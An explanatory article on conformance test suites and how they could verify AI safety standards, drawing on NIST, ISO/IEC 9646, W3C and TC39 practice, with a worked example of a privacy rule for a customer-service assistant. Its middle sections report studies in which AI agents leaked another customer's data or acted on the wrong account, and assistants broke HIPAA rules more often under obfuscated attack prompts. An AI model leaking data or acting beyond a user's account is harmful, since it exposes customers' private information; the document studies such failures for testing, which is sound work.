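# Conformance Test Suites for AI Safety Standards: When to Write Them and What They Can Verify

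## What a conformance test suite is

A conformance test suite is a collection of tests, each with an expected result, that checks whether a product does what a written standard requires. Software engineers have used such suites for decades on programming languages, network protocols and web formats. The method could in principle extend to artificial intelligence (AI). When a developer says that its AI system meets a safety standard, customers, regulators and the public can rarely inspect the inside of the system to check. They can sometimes give it inputs and compare the outputs with what the standard requires, and a test suite organises that comparison.

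### Standards, requirements and claims

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), follows the international standards bodies ISO and IEC in defining a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A standard's normative requirements are the statements that a conforming product must satisfy, usually worded with "shall" or "must". The informative text around them, such as examples and background, helps the reader but imposes no requirements. Conformance is a product's fulfilment of the normative requirements. ISO documents now mostly call this "conformity".

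*QA Framework* (Dubost, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2005), a guide for people who write specifications at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), has a conformance clause as its first requirement. This section of a standard identifies which kinds of product can conform and what criteria they must satisfy before anyone may claim that they do. *Conformance Testing* (Gray, Goldfine and colleagues), NIST's fullest account of the subject, describes standards with levels, where level 1 is a basic core and each higher level adds functions, and standards with profiles, which are subsets for a particular community of users. The Ada programming language standard forbids extensions, whereas most standards allow them so long as the required functions still work exactly as written. Two products can therefore conform to the same standard and do rather different things. According to NIST's *Overview of Conformance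 Testing* (1999), conformance to a standard has no definition if the standard has neither a conformance clause nor a companion standard on test methods.

A claim of conformance needs the same precision. The template from Dubost and colleagues includes the specification's title, version and date, the product's name and version, the type of conformance and the date of the claim. They also recommend attaching a checklist of the features that the product implements, but warn that a "yes" on the checklist does not mean that anyone has tested the feature. The statement "our model meets the standard" would omit most of these details. An AI developer can change a model, its standing instructions and its safety filters separately, so the product's name alone may not identify the system under test, which is the exact product, version and configuration being tested.

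Testing is one form of conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines as a demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. Inspection, auditing and certification are other forms. The object can be a product, process, person or organisation, and the result can be negative. A tester follows a set procedure to determine a characteristic of the object, whereas an inspector may rely on professional judgement where the requirements are general.

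### The suite and the programme around it

Gray and colleagues list four parts of a conformance testing programme: the standard, the test tool, the testing procedures, and the organisations that do the testing, issue certificates and settle disputes. The test tool is usually a suite, which pairs legal and illegal inputs with the results a conforming product would give. For XML, a format for structured documents, a legal input might be a well-formed file that the software must accept, and an illegal one might be a file with a missing closing tag that it must reject. The XML suite described in NIST's *What is this thing called Conformance?*, a bulletin of January 2001, held over 2,000 test files, each with a description so that a user could trace it to the specification. NIST also counts the instructions and documentation as part of the suite.

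The procedures tell a tester how to run the tests and what to do when one fails. Gray and colleagues want them written before testing begins, in enough detail that someone else could repeat the work and get the same results. Disputes go to a control board, whose members would ideally be impartial experts but in practice mostly come from the testing laboratories and the standards body. Some programmes certify only products with no errors, while others certify that the testing was completed and publish the errors for buyers to judge. Gray and colleagues also describe a compromise: a product with no errors gets a certificate for, say, two years, and one with errors gets a certificate for one year, after which the supplier must correct the errors to renew. Anyone relying on a certificate needs to know which rule the issuer applied.

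Anyone can run a conformance test suite without a certification programme, because the suite consists of files and instructions. NIST's 2001 bulletin describes how developers on the early web did this by downloading public suites, testing their own software and fixing what failed. A certification programme needs a suite or some other test tool, since otherwise its laboratories would have nothing to run and its certifiers would have no results to judge. Whether a programme is worth having depends on how the risk of nonconformance compares with the cost of running the programme. The suite may well be the most expensive component.

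The same could happen in AI. A group could publish a suite for a safety standard well before any laboratory was ready to use it. The first reported passes would then come from developers' own runs, and readers would have to trust that the developers had followed the procedures and reported every result.

### What a fail and a pass establish

Gray and colleagues consider it generally impossible to prove that a product is correct in every respect when its specification is nontrivial and written in ordinary language. Part of the reason is the number of tests required. NIST's 1999 overview gives the example of POSIX, a family of standards for operating system interfaces, one part of which has about 37 distinct error conditions. Because one error can affect the detection of another, an exhaustive test would have to cover every combination of them, which would take 2 to the 37th power, or about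 137 billion, tests. Even a form with 13 fields and three possible entries in each has 1,594,323 combinations. Testers therefore settle for trying each option on its own and perhaps some of the combinations.

Testers instead use falsification testing, in which they look for errors and draw conclusions from what they find. If a standard requires a certain output for a certain input, a product that gives a different output does not conform. A product that gives the right output may conform, or it may violate the standard somewhere that no test has reached. Skall (2001), also of NIST, wrote in his slides that tests "prove non-conformance; can never prove conformance". Passing every test still justifies some confidence, and a larger and more varied set of inputs justifies more, though NIST's accounts of the method don't quantify it.

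This asymmetry helps outsiders, because a single reproducible failure is enough to refute a developer's claim of conformance, however many other tests the system passes. But the expected result must follow from the standard, and test writers can make mistakes. They also find errors and ambiguities in the specification itself, according to NIST's bulletin. The failure must also be repeatable, which is easier to arrange for an XML processor than for an AI model that can answer the same question differently each time.

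A W3C slide recommends that an implementer claim, at most, that its product passed a specific version of the test suite, which seems right here. This claim is narrower than "conforms to the standard", and another person could check it by running the same version again. It also concerns only outputs. Skall describes conformance testing as black-box testing, in which the tester has no access to the product's internal structure, so a pass doesn't show how the product arrived at the right answer.

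### Conformance and safety

Even proof that a product conforms to a standard would not prove that the product is safe. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot whose buyers want confidence in its electrical safety, when the standard covers only the cord. A pot with a dangerous heating element could meet every requirement, pass every test and be correctly certified. The fault would lie in the choice of standard, not in the laboratory's work.

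A product can pass every test and still be unsafe, because the tests only sample the requirements and the requirements cover only some of the hazards. Adding tests makes a pass stronger evidence of conformance, but it does nothing about a hazard that the standard leaves out, because, as NIST's *Conformance Testing 101* explains, there can be no conformance test for behaviour that the specification does not define. For example, an AI safety standard might require a chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons but have no requirement on what it may do with access to a company's email. Even a perfect score on ten thousand weapons questions would not be evidence that the chatbot uses email safely.

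A product can also do what a standard is meant to ensure and still fail to conform to it. Carnahan and Phelps contrast a performance standard for water pipes, which sets the pressure a pipe must withstand and a test for it, with a design standard that requires copper of a given gauge and diameter. A stainless steel pipe might withstand the pressure but would not conform to the design standard. An AI standard that prescribes a particular safeguard, rather than the result the safeguard should achieve, would have the same weakness, although checking for the safeguard might be far easier than measuring the result.

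Conformance can have legal consequences even if both gaps remain. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) notes that under the European Union's AI Act, following a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal gives a presumption of conformity with the law, but only for the requirements the standard covers.

### Benchmarks, red-teaming and audits

People in AI already test their systems a great deal, but most of this testing is not conformance testing. A benchmark is a set of tasks that mainly produces a score, which is used to rank systems or track progress. Conformance testing compares each product with a standard, and Gray and colleagues stress that it does not judge whether one product is better than another. A model that scores 85 on a benchmark is ahead of one that scores 80, but neither score is a pass until a standard sets a threshold. With that requirement in place, the same questions could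 also serve as a conformance test.

A test result can count as conformance only if there is a standard with stated requirements to test against, and vendors' language tends to blur this. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) recommends standardised suites of benchmarks and adversarial tests so that buyers can compare the security of different AI systems and providers. Such suites might be repeatable and useful to a buyer, but they would still need such a standard to test conformance.

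In a red-team exercise, people attack a system as an adversary might, looking for faults that nobody has listed in advance. They change course as they learn, so there is no fixed set of inputs and usually no table of expected results. If they find nothing, the system may still have faults that they missed with the time and access they had. If they find a serious fault, the system may still conform, because the standard may not mention that fault. The Cisco report presents standardised evaluation as an advance on ad hoc penetration testing, the equivalent practice in computer security. Standardised evaluation is more repeatable, but a fixed suite covers only what its writers thought to test, which is a reason to keep red-teaming alongside it. A later version of the suite can include a test for a fault that a red team found, provided that the standard has, or is given, a requirement that covers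 it.

A management-system audit examines an organisation instead of a product. Auditors read policies and records and check whether staff follow the policies. The best-known example in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, whose clauses cover matters such as leadership, planning, support and performance evaluation. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposal for adding technical evidence to these audits, states that conformity to ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify the safety or security of a deployed AI system. A certificate shows something about how a developer runs its work, but not whether a particular model refuses a particular request. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likewise focuses on third-party assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices.

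Audits are still needed for requirements about what a company does, such as keeping records or assigning responsibility, because no set of inputs to a model could check them. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) proposes that a provider assemble a portfolio in which each claim is supported by a test report or a process record. A conformance suite can supply the test reports.

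### Who does the checking

In first-party assessment, the supplier checks its own product, either directly or through a consultant working under its control. In second-party assessment, the buyer does the checking. In third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user. A declaration is a supplier's own formal statement of conformity, while certification is such a statement from a third party. Accreditation is a third party's formal recognition that a laboratory or certification body is competent and impartial.

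These are the ISO/IEC meanings, and not everyone uses them. The *GLOSSARY of Conformance Terminology* from OASIS, a consortium that writes standards for data exchange, defines certification as a document attesting that an implementation conforms, with no condition on who issues it. A reader who sees "certified" in a company's announcement should therefore check who issued the certification.

Carnahan and Phelps think a supplier's declaration suits cases where nonconformity would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with it. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists high risk among the reasons for using a third party. Standards bodies mostly leave the choice to regulators, buyers and the owners of testing programmes. Under ISO's "neutrality principle", which ANSI sets out in guidance for committees, a standard should not favour one type of assessment over another.

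A suite can serve any of these parties, since a developer and an independent laboratory can run the same tests and compare results. Anyone writing an AI safety standard still has to decide whether to write the tests before the requirements are final, alongside them, or after publication. It is also an open question how much outsiders could verify with a suite that is fixed in advance and that the developer may have read closely.

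## How a written requirement becomes a test

Decades ago, network engineers set down a series of small steps for getting from a sentence in a standard to a recorded pass or fail. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1994), the first part of a standard usually called ISO/IEC 9646, explains how to test products against the Open Systems Interconnection protocols, a family of rules for exchanging data between computers. The counterpart text from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (1995), remains in force, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) still uses this method to develop most of its test specifications. OASIS's *Test Assertions Guidelines Version 1.0* (2013) covers the early steps in more detail, using examples about an imaginary "widget". The OASIS consortium had already adopted the model behind these guidelines as a standard (OASIS, 2012).

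Two invented requirements illustrate the steps. The first, from a protocol standard, is that the server must reject a malformed message. The second, from an AI safety standard, is that a customer-service assistant shall not disclose one customer's personal data to another. Each is a single sentence with a clear "must" or "shall", but the privacy rule takes far more work to test.

### From requirement to verdict

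The test writer first lists every normative requirement and gives each an identifier. ETSI recommends a single catalogue when the requirements come from several documents. Anyone can then use the list to see which requirements have tests. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, has a traceability file for this purpose.

Next, the writer turns each requirement into one or more test assertions. A test assertion has a target, which is the kind of product it applies to, and a predicate, which is a statement about the target that is either true or false. The predicate leaves out the word "must", and the writer records the requirement's force separately as a prescription level: mandatory, preferred or permitted. For the server rule, the predicate might be "if a message has no length field, the server answers with error code 12 and does not act on the message".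 To write this, the writer has to find out what "malformed" and "reject" mean in the standard. If the standard doesn't specify whether a server may reject a message by silently closing the connection, the writer has found a gap in it.

Some requirements need to be split into separate assertions so that the test report shows which part failed. In one OASIS example, a medium-size widget must use exactly one AA battery encased in a battery holder, which becomes one assertion for the battery and one for the holder. The writer can also attach a prerequisite, such as "the widget is medium-size". If the prerequisite is false, the result is "not qualified" rather than a pass or a fail. If the requirement were instead tested as "if the widget is medium-size, then it uses one battery", every small widget would pass, because ordinary logic counts such a statement as true whenever the "if" part is false.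 Likewise, without a prerequisite, an assistant with no access to customer records would pass the privacy test only because the test doesn't apply to it.

The writer then states the purpose of each test in a sentence or two, for example "to check that the server rejects a message with no length field". The writer expands this into what ISO/IEC 9646 calls an abstract test case, a full description of the actions that achieve the purpose. It must be complete enough to give one unambiguous verdict for every outcome the tester might observe. It must also start and finish in a stable state, so the tester can run it on its own. For the server rule, the tester would open a connection, send the faulty message, wait up to five seconds for the error code, check that the server has not acted on the message, and close the connection.

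A programmer turns the abstract case into an executable one. ETSI's test writers use a language called TTCN-3, which existing tools can compile into a working suite. The test harness sends the message and records the reply in a log detailed enough for someone else to check the verdict. A pass requires evidence that the product met the requirement and no violation of the protocol elsewhere in the exchange. A fail means the product broke the requirement or some other invalid event occurred. The verdict is inconclusive if the outcome supports neither, perhaps because the network went down before the server replied. ISO/IEC 9646 has a separate label for an error in the test itself, which keeps the tester's mistakes out of the supplier's results.

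A server that rejects every message would pass this test, so the suite also needs a well-formed message that the server must accept. Likewise, an assistant that refuses to discuss any order would never disclose anyone's data. The suite therefore needs conversations in which customers ask for their own data, and the standard needs a requirement that the assistant provide it.

### The supplier's declaration

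Most standards have optional features, and failing a product for lacking one would be unfair. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1995), the seventh part of ISO/IEC 9646, deals with this through an implementation conformance statement, in which the supplier declares what the product can do. The supplier makes this statement by filling in a questionnaire that must come with the protocol standard. Each row has a number, a description of a capability, a status such as "o" for optional or "m" for mandatory, and a space for the supplier's answer. A profile for a particular community can change an "o" to an "m", which makes "yes" the only acceptable answer. The protocol standard's conformance clause must also require any supplier who claims conformance to complete the form.

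The laboratory first compares the supplier's answers with the standard. A "no" beside a mandatory capability is a problem even before testing starts. The laboratory then selects the tests, including capability tests for every mandatory capability and only those optional ones that the supplier says it supports. It fills in practical details, such as network addresses and timer values, from a second document.

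An AI safety standard could use the same two documents. The form for a customer-service assistant might ask whether the assistant can read order records, change an order, or remember earlier conversations. The second document would give the model version, standing instructions, filter settings and test accounts. If the supplier answered "no" on memory, the laboratory would drop the tests for data that leaks from one conversation into the next. This is reasonable as long as the answer is true, but if the supplier switched memory on a month later, the earlier tests would not have covered the new risk. A supplier of network equipment has little reason to hide a feature it wants to sell, but an AI developer may not know everything its model can do, so it would make sense for an AI suite to include a few tests for capabilities the supplier has declared absent.

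### Decisions the privacy rule needs

For the server rule, the test writer can get most of the necessary information from the standard's definition of the message format. This definition determines which messages are malformed, and the writer can go through them by type, such as those with a missing field, a wrong length or an illegal character. The privacy rule has no such definition, because customers can ask about orders in any words they like.

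The writer must therefore choose a range of situations. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for building audits of generative AI, does this with an explicit grid. Its case study combined six forbidden behaviours with four interaction conditions and had five scenarios for each of the 24 combinations, making 120 test cases. A grid lets readers see what is missing. Conversation length matters too, since an assistant might follow the rule on the first question and break it on the tenth. *Loose Lips* (2026), which compares existing privacy benchmarks, shows that they differ in how many turns they allow and whether they involve one agent or several. None of them is officially recognised as covering the right range for a privacy rule.

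Some important situations to test involve no attacker. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) took 87 tasks for a retail service agent and added another customer to the store's database with the same name and zip code as the customer making the request. When the added customer was listed first, the agents leaked that customer's data and made changes to the wrong account. When the lookup also checked the street, the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without the added customer. The weakness was in the lookup tool as much as in the model, so a test of the model alone would have missed it.

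When a test involves an attacker, the test writer must decide how hard the attacker tries. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant on three rules drawn from HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information. The unprotected assistant broke the rules on 2% of plain prompts and 58% of prompts with obfuscated wording. Filtering its output reduced the rate for obfuscated prompts to 8%. These figures are rough because there were only 20 prompts of each kind, but the choice of prompts clearly could decide whether this assistant passed. The server rule doesn't have this difficulty, since a message without a length field is the same whoever sends it.

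The word "disclose" also needs a definition. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* counts a full-value leak when the user sees a message repeating a value, such as an email address or order number, that is in the other customer's records but not in the user's own. It separately counts messages that name only the other customer's street. Without the exclusion for the user's own records, the assistant would fail for mentioning a zip code that both customers share. But this definition covers only what the user sees. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, points out that sensitive data can leak at any step, including when an agent queries a database, calls an outside tool or writes to its memory. An assistant that sends customer B's address to an outside delivery service while helping customer A may have broken the rule without showing A anything, so the standard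 has to specify whether that counts as disclosure.

Finally, someone must decide how often the assistant may fail. The privacy rule as written allows no failures, so a single confirmed disclosure is a fail. ISO/IEC 9646 is little help here because it explicitly excludes reliability and robustness from conformance testing. It also expects a repeated test on the same product under the same conditions to give the same verdict, but repeating a single conversation with an AI model may give a different one. One solution is to give the verdict on a batch of conversations, with a maximum number of disclosures for the batch. Repeating the whole batch will usually give the same verdict unless the assistant's true failure rate is close to the limit.

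With these decisions made, the two tests might look like this:

| Part of the test | Server rule | Privacy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The connection is open | The user has signed in as customer A, and the database also holds customer B, with the same name and zip code |
| Input | One message with no length field | A set of conversations of up to 20 turns, some with obfuscated requests |
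| Expected result | Error code 12, and no action on the message | No message to A contains a value found only in B's records |
| Method of judging | Comparison with the error code | A search for B's values, and a judge for hints and paraphrases |
| Verdict covers | One exchange | The whole set, with a maximum number of disclosures |

Every entry in the server column comes from the protocol standard or follows easily from it, while almost every entry in the privacy column is a choice on which competent people could disagree.

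### How the tester knows the right answer

In software engineering, a "test oracle" is whatever a tester uses to determine the correct result, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of finding one. For the server rule, the oracle is the protocol's list of error codes. A customer's question about a delivery has thousands of acceptable answers, too many to list, so the tester needs another way to distinguish them from unacceptable ones.

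Exact matching still works for part of the privacy rule. The tester can put a made-up order number in customer B's record and search the transcript for it. The search is easy to run, and repeating it on the same transcript gives the same result. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) extends the idea to the steps an agent takes. A single task specification states who may access which data and who may communicate with whom. The harness derives checks from it, including checks for data leaks, and hides them from the agents until the run is over. With these checks, the auditor doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it did.

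But a search for the order number will miss an assistant that spells the number out in words, or that tells customer A that "the other Ms Lee" has ordered a hospital bed. OASIS calls this kind of partial test a "larger interpretation" of the requirement. It accepts more assistants than the requirement does, so only a fail is conclusive. Similarly, if a widget must be red and the laboratory can recognise only blue and yellow, the writer can test that the widget is neither blue nor yellow, but a widget that passes may still not be red.

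Human raters can recognise a hint or a paraphrase, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Datla and colleagues had pairs of trained annotators read policy documents. The annotators' agreement on whether a rule was testable was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement on whom a rule applied to was 0.63. They were interpreting rules rather than judging conversations, but a rater also has to interpret the privacy rule to apply it to a transcript. A suite with human raters needs written instructions, worked examples of borderline cases and a procedure for settling disagreements.

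Many AI researchers now use another AI model as the judge. *SpecEval* (2025) automates almost the whole process of testing models against the behaviour specifications their developers publish. For each statement in a specification, one model writes prompts, the developer's model answers them, and a third model scores each answer yes or no. People reviewed only a small part of the prompts. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives its judges a narrower job. It uses a separate judge for each behaviour and instructs it to count only what the agent does after the test begins. This probably makes verdicts easier to dispute, because a reader can compare one answer with one definition.

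A model judge can misinterpret a rule, and agreement with another model doesn't rule this out. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translated an airline's written policy into formal logic, then compared the translation's decisions with those of a model judge that was given the original text. The same underlying model did the translating and the judging, so agreement between the two measures consistency with that model's interpretation of the policy, and both could share a mistake. A product's verdict may also change when the laboratory moves to a newer judge, even if the product has not changed, so the suite should fix the judge's version and instructions just as it fixes the prompts. The judge's error rate also affects how many conversations a laboratory needs to run.

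The privacy rule is probably best tested with a mixture of methods. An exact search would catch planted values, a model judge would look for hints and paraphrases, and people would review every failure the judge reports and a sample of the passes. The exact search alone would settle many of the clearest cases, and a supplier would find those results hard to contest.

### Deriving tests from policy text

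This work is slow, and the most direct attempt to automate it is Policy→Tests, a system that Datla and colleagues built. It splits a policy document into paragraphs and can filter for wording that suggests an obligation. A language model then rewrites each obligation as a rule in a fixed format, with fields for the hazard, the people it applies to, the conditions, the exceptions and the evidence required. A second model call checks for faults, such as an exception that conflicts with the requirement, and a third makes small repairs. The system then merges duplicates, and a model decides whether each rule has an objective pass–fail criterion and what kind of evidence would settle it, such as system logs, configuration files, or the system's inputs and outputs. For rules that can be tested through inputs and outputs, the model also writes sample prompts, some harmless and some meant to provoke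 a violation.

The process was cheap, at about $20 for four documents, and took between half an hour and three hours for each. Datla and colleagues reported these results:

| Document | Distinct rules | Tagged as testable | Testable by input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (parts) | 117 | 43.6% | 7 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 77 | 85.7% | 31 |
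| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard v2 | 140 | 75.0% | 7 |

"Testable" is used broadly here and includes rules that someone would check by reading logs or records. An outsider could test only 45 of the 385 rules, about 12%, by sending inputs to the system, and none of those 45 came from the EU AI Act. HIPAA's rules were testable this way much more often, perhaps because many of them, like the invented privacy rule, concern who may receive which information. Such a privacy rule may therefore be among the easier AI rules to test, even with all the decisions it requires.

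These counts depend on a language model's judgement, and the extraction was uneven. The pipeline produced a rule for 55% of the passages that human annotators had marked in the EU AI Act and for 71% to 76% in the other three documents. Datla and colleagues say their rules closely match those of human annotators. This is fair for finding the right passages, but the contents of the fields scored only 0.24 to 0.30 for similarity to the human versions, where 1 is a perfect match. A stronger model with the repair step reached 0.39. They also report that the pipeline can drop qualifiers and blur the difference between "may", "should" and "shall". This is a serious fault for a conformance suite because it could turn a recommendation into a mandatory requirement and fail a product that conforms.

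Datla and colleagues describe the rules as inputs to testing tools "rather than tests themselves". Their pipeline roughly covers listing requirements and drafting assertions, and adds some sample inputs. A person still has to set the range of situations, the strength of the attacker and the tolerable failure rate, because the model can't extract these from a policy document that omits them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* offers two useful checks on any such translation. Coverage means that every relevant requirement has a formal rule, and faithfulness means that every formal rule has a basis in the requirement it encodes. To check faithfulness, its pipeline has a model translate each rule back into English without seeing the source text, then compares the result with the original.

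MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, released a template for documenting tests, the AI Safety Test Specification Schema, along with an early proof-of-concept benchmark. The template has fields for the test's purpose, the hazards, languages and media it covers, its expected inputs and outputs, the characteristics of the people who rate the answers, the environment it runs in, the scoring method and the revision history. A completed form would answer many of the questions that the privacy rule raises, and would let a second laboratory repeat the test. But the fields that MLCommons describes link a test to a hazard, while a conformance test must be linked to a numbered requirement in a standard. Adding a field for that would be simple if a standard with testable requirements existed.

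### Wording that makes a requirement testable

If a standard says "the provider shall take appropriate measures to protect customers' data", two competent testers could read the same transcript and disagree about whether the provider conformed, without either misreading the standard. The words "sufficient", "adequate" and "robust" cause the same problem, which is common in the standards being drafted for EU law. With such wording, a test suite has no expected result to compare with the output, so an auditor has to judge whether the provider conformed.

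A testable requirement says that under conditions C, the system shall do X, or shall do Y at a rate below r. The privacy rule might become "In conversations of up to 20 turns, drawn from the scenarios in Annex A and including the attacks in Annex B, the assistant shall send a user values found only in another customer's records in fewer than one conversation in 1,000." A tester could work from this, although it would take many conversations to show that the rate is so low. Readers can also dispute the limit, which they couldn't do when the rule said only "appropriate". They might argue, for example, that one in 1,000 is far too many for a company with a million customers.

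The new wording is more precise, but it doesn't cover hints and paraphrases, and a developer could satisfy it while leaking data in a way that Annex B doesn't include. Prescribing one method of protection, as the water-pipe standard does with copper, would be too strict, because it would fail systems that protect the data by other means. OASIS gives the example of a laboratory that can recognise only carmine red. Its test passes only red widgets, but it also fails widgets in other shades of red. A sensible compromise is to keep the broad prohibition as a requirement for auditors, put the measurable one beneath it for testers, and state that passing the tests does not establish that the broad requirement is met.

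The numbers and annexes belong in the standard. If the committee leaves them out, the first person to write a test will have to choose them, and that person may work for the company whose product is being tested.

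## When standards bodies require the tests to be written

Writing the first test for a standard reveals any number or definition the committee has left out, which helps most while the committee can still change the text. Some standards bodies therefore use tests in a process gate, a condition that a draft must meet before it can advance. W3C, the JavaScript committee TC39, and the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol have published both their rules and their reasons.

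### Three meanings of "tests first"

People who recommend writing "tests first" can mean at least three different things:

- before the text is drafted, so that the committee writes its text to describe behaviour that a test already checks
- before the text is final, while the committee can still correct a draft
- before products are built, so that engineers have something to test their work against from the start

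A committee can do one of these without the others. It could publish a final standard that no one has implemented and write the suite a year later, in time for the first products but too late to fix the text. By contrast, under the exit criteria for W3C's *HTML5.3*, a version of the language of web pages, the working group would accept a new feature only if at least two independent products on public release already supported it, so a test for such a feature could come before the final text but not before the products.

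AI safety standards are in much the same position as HTML. The models they would cover are already on the market, so it is too late to have tests before there are any products. A committee starting now could still have tests ready before its text is final and before developers train their next models.

### W3C and implementation experience

A W3C standard begins as a Working Draft. It becomes a Candidate Recommendation once the working group considers it complete and people outside the group have reviewed it, and it ends as a Recommendation. On 18 August 2025, W3C (2025) removed a phase between the last two, Proposed Recommendation, but kept the qualifications for becoming a Recommendation. The conditions that older guides attach to Proposed Recommendation therefore now mostly apply when a standard leaves Candidate Recommendation.

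The most important of these conditions is implementation experience, meaning evidence that people can build working products from the text. W3C's *Process Document* (2023), the edition before the current one, lists six questions for W3C's staff to consider, none of which mentions a test suite. They include whether products implement every feature, whether independent products work together, and whether anyone other than the specification's authors has built one.

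W3C's staff guide to the current rules, *Organize a Technical Report Transition (2025 Process)*, is similar. Before a draft becomes a Candidate Recommendation, the group must document how it will demonstrate implementation experience. The guide prompts the group to consider whether tests are available for this, and whether it expects two complete products or only two implementations of each feature, perhaps spread over several products. Before the draft becomes a Recommendation, the group must show that it has this experience. W3C's staff can accept minimal experience if there is a compelling reason, which they must explain to the members who review the draft.

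A test suite is therefore not strictly compulsory at W3C, though most groups would find it hard to do without one. W3C's *Test Development FAQ*, last edited in 2010, says the most practical way to meet the condition is a set of tests that covers most of the features, with at least two implementations passing each test. It also warns that W3C's Director would probably insist on a suite for any technology that a group could sensibly test. Groups have applied this differently. The HTML 5.3 criteria allow a test suite as one way to show that products work alike. For WebTransport, which lets web applications exchange data with servers with little delay, the group's own suite must show that two independent browsers support every required feature, according to CADE's *W3C advances WebTransport browser API towards recommendation*.

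The 2023 edition was stricter about one shortcut. A group could update a published Recommendation without a formal review if, among other conditions, two implementers had each built every change into a product. The group had to show this with passing results on a test suite that covered the changes extensively, unless its charter set an alternative. W3C said it made these criteria strict to reduce the need for expert judgement and to let groups assess themselves. So W3C relied most on tests where no expert would check the decision in advance. Much the same reasoning would apply to an AI developer that assesses its own model.

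W3C's advice on when to start writing tests has been fairly consistent. Its 2006 article *The specification food chain* describes two models of test development. In the waterfall model, the group writes the specification first and produces tests when it reaches Candidate Recommendation and needs implementations. In the test-driven model, someone suggests a feature and the group designs a test case before writing any prose. The group then writes the prose from the test and an implementation of it, and will probably have a mature suite by Candidate Recommendation. Some groups mix the two models.

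At the time, W3C's quality assurance team was encouraging groups to write more tests from the start, partly to check the specification. If a feature is hard to write a test for, it is often too complex or its text is too ambiguous. An early test would expose faults like the undefined "disclose" in the privacy rule.

The FAQ is more cautious. It recommends planning the tests when work on the specification begins and starting to write them when the text is reasonably stable but not yet frozen. It calls the test-driven approach interesting but significantly more work, since the group must keep changing the tests to match the text. Older W3C guidelines describe tests and implementations as naturally growing in parallel, each helping the other.

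In *Testing standards* (2017), Anne van Kesteren criticized W3C for working on test suites without going as far as test-driven development or making sure that the suites fully covered the standards. He also criticized WHATWG, the other main group writing web standards, where people had assumed that a sufficiently detailed text would lead to compatible products. He wanted people to develop standards, tests and implementations in tandem, and to treat a standard with no plan for testing as a red flag. He singled out TC39 for praise.

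### TC39 and the frozen design

Each proposed JavaScript feature has a champion, a committee member who develops and argues for it. The proposal passes through numbered stages, and its tests go into Test262, the language's conformance suite. Until 2023, the committee chose a solution in Stage 2 and recommended it for implementation once it reached Stage 3. Test writing also took place in Stage 3, when browser engineers were already implementing the feature. If a test writer then found a fault in the design, the champion had to change the proposal and the engineers had to change their unfinished code.

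Michael Ficarra (2023), in *reducing wasted effort due to proposal churn*, argued that the committee was doing this work in the wrong order. Any step in developing a feature can reveal problems with it, but some steps take far more effort than others. If the committee starts with the steps that take the least effort, it will find many of the problems before anyone has done the most laborious work. Reviewing a text usually takes less effort than writing a full set of tests for it, which in turn takes less than building the feature into several browsers.

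Ficarra thought that requiring tests before Stage 3 would not solve the problem by itself, because the committee could still go back and forth on design choices in Stage 2. Suppose a champion writes 50 tests assuming that a function reports an error on empty input, and the committee then decides that the function should return an empty result. Someone has to find and rewrite every test that depended on the old choice, and may have to do so again if the committee changes its mind.

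Ficarra therefore proposed a new stage, now called Stage 2.7, in which the committee commits to the design and the champion writes the tests, but no one yet recommends that browsers implement the feature. Under the current TC39 process, a proposal enters this stage with a complete specification text approved by the relevant editors and by reviewers the committee has picked. The reviewers should not have written the text themselves. From then on, the committee requests only changes that come out of testing, implementation or usage. For example, the champion can still fix two steps of the text if a test shows that they contradict each other, but a committee member can no longer ask to rename a function just because they prefer a different name.

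A TC39 proposal reaches Stage 3 when it has "sufficient testing" and appropriate experience from prototypes. Stage 4, the last stage, requires two compatible implementations that pass the Test262 tests and significant experience with the feature in real use. TC39 thus uses the suite twice, first to decide whether browsers should start work and later to check the results.

Ficarra expected the champion, or someone working with the champion, to write the tests. The committee would decide whether they were adequate. He admitted that this decision might be subjective and left open setting an objective minimum later. Other people review the test code. Igalia (2024), a software company, had several Test262 reviewers on its compilers team and was working towards a testing plan for every new proposal, so that more people could contribute tests.

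Ficarra thinks the new stage doesn't necessarily slow a proposal down. A champion who is confident in the design can write the tests during Stage 2 and go straight to Stage 3, at the risk of having to redo them. The committee may also skip parts of the process when the scope of a change warrants it.

Ficarra's argument depends on how much work each activity takes, and that would be different for an AI safety standard. The models already exist, so a committee could try a draft test on several of them the same day. Building the suite would take the most work, because it needs attack scenarios, trained raters and checks on any model that acts as judge. There is therefore less reason to finish the tests before anyone builds a product, but more reason to settle the design before writing them all. If raters had already labelled 5,000 conversations when the committee decided that sending an address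 to a delivery company counts as disclosure, they would have to go back through the transcripts.

### The Model Context Protocol and SEP-2484

The Model Context Protocol sets rules for the messages that programs exchange when an AI application uses an outside tool, such as a calendar or a database. Many developers handle these messages through a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made library for their programming language. People who want to change the protocol write a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). Two SEPs concern conformance tests, SEP-1730 (October 2025) and SEP-2484 (March 2026), and both have Final status on the protocol's official list.

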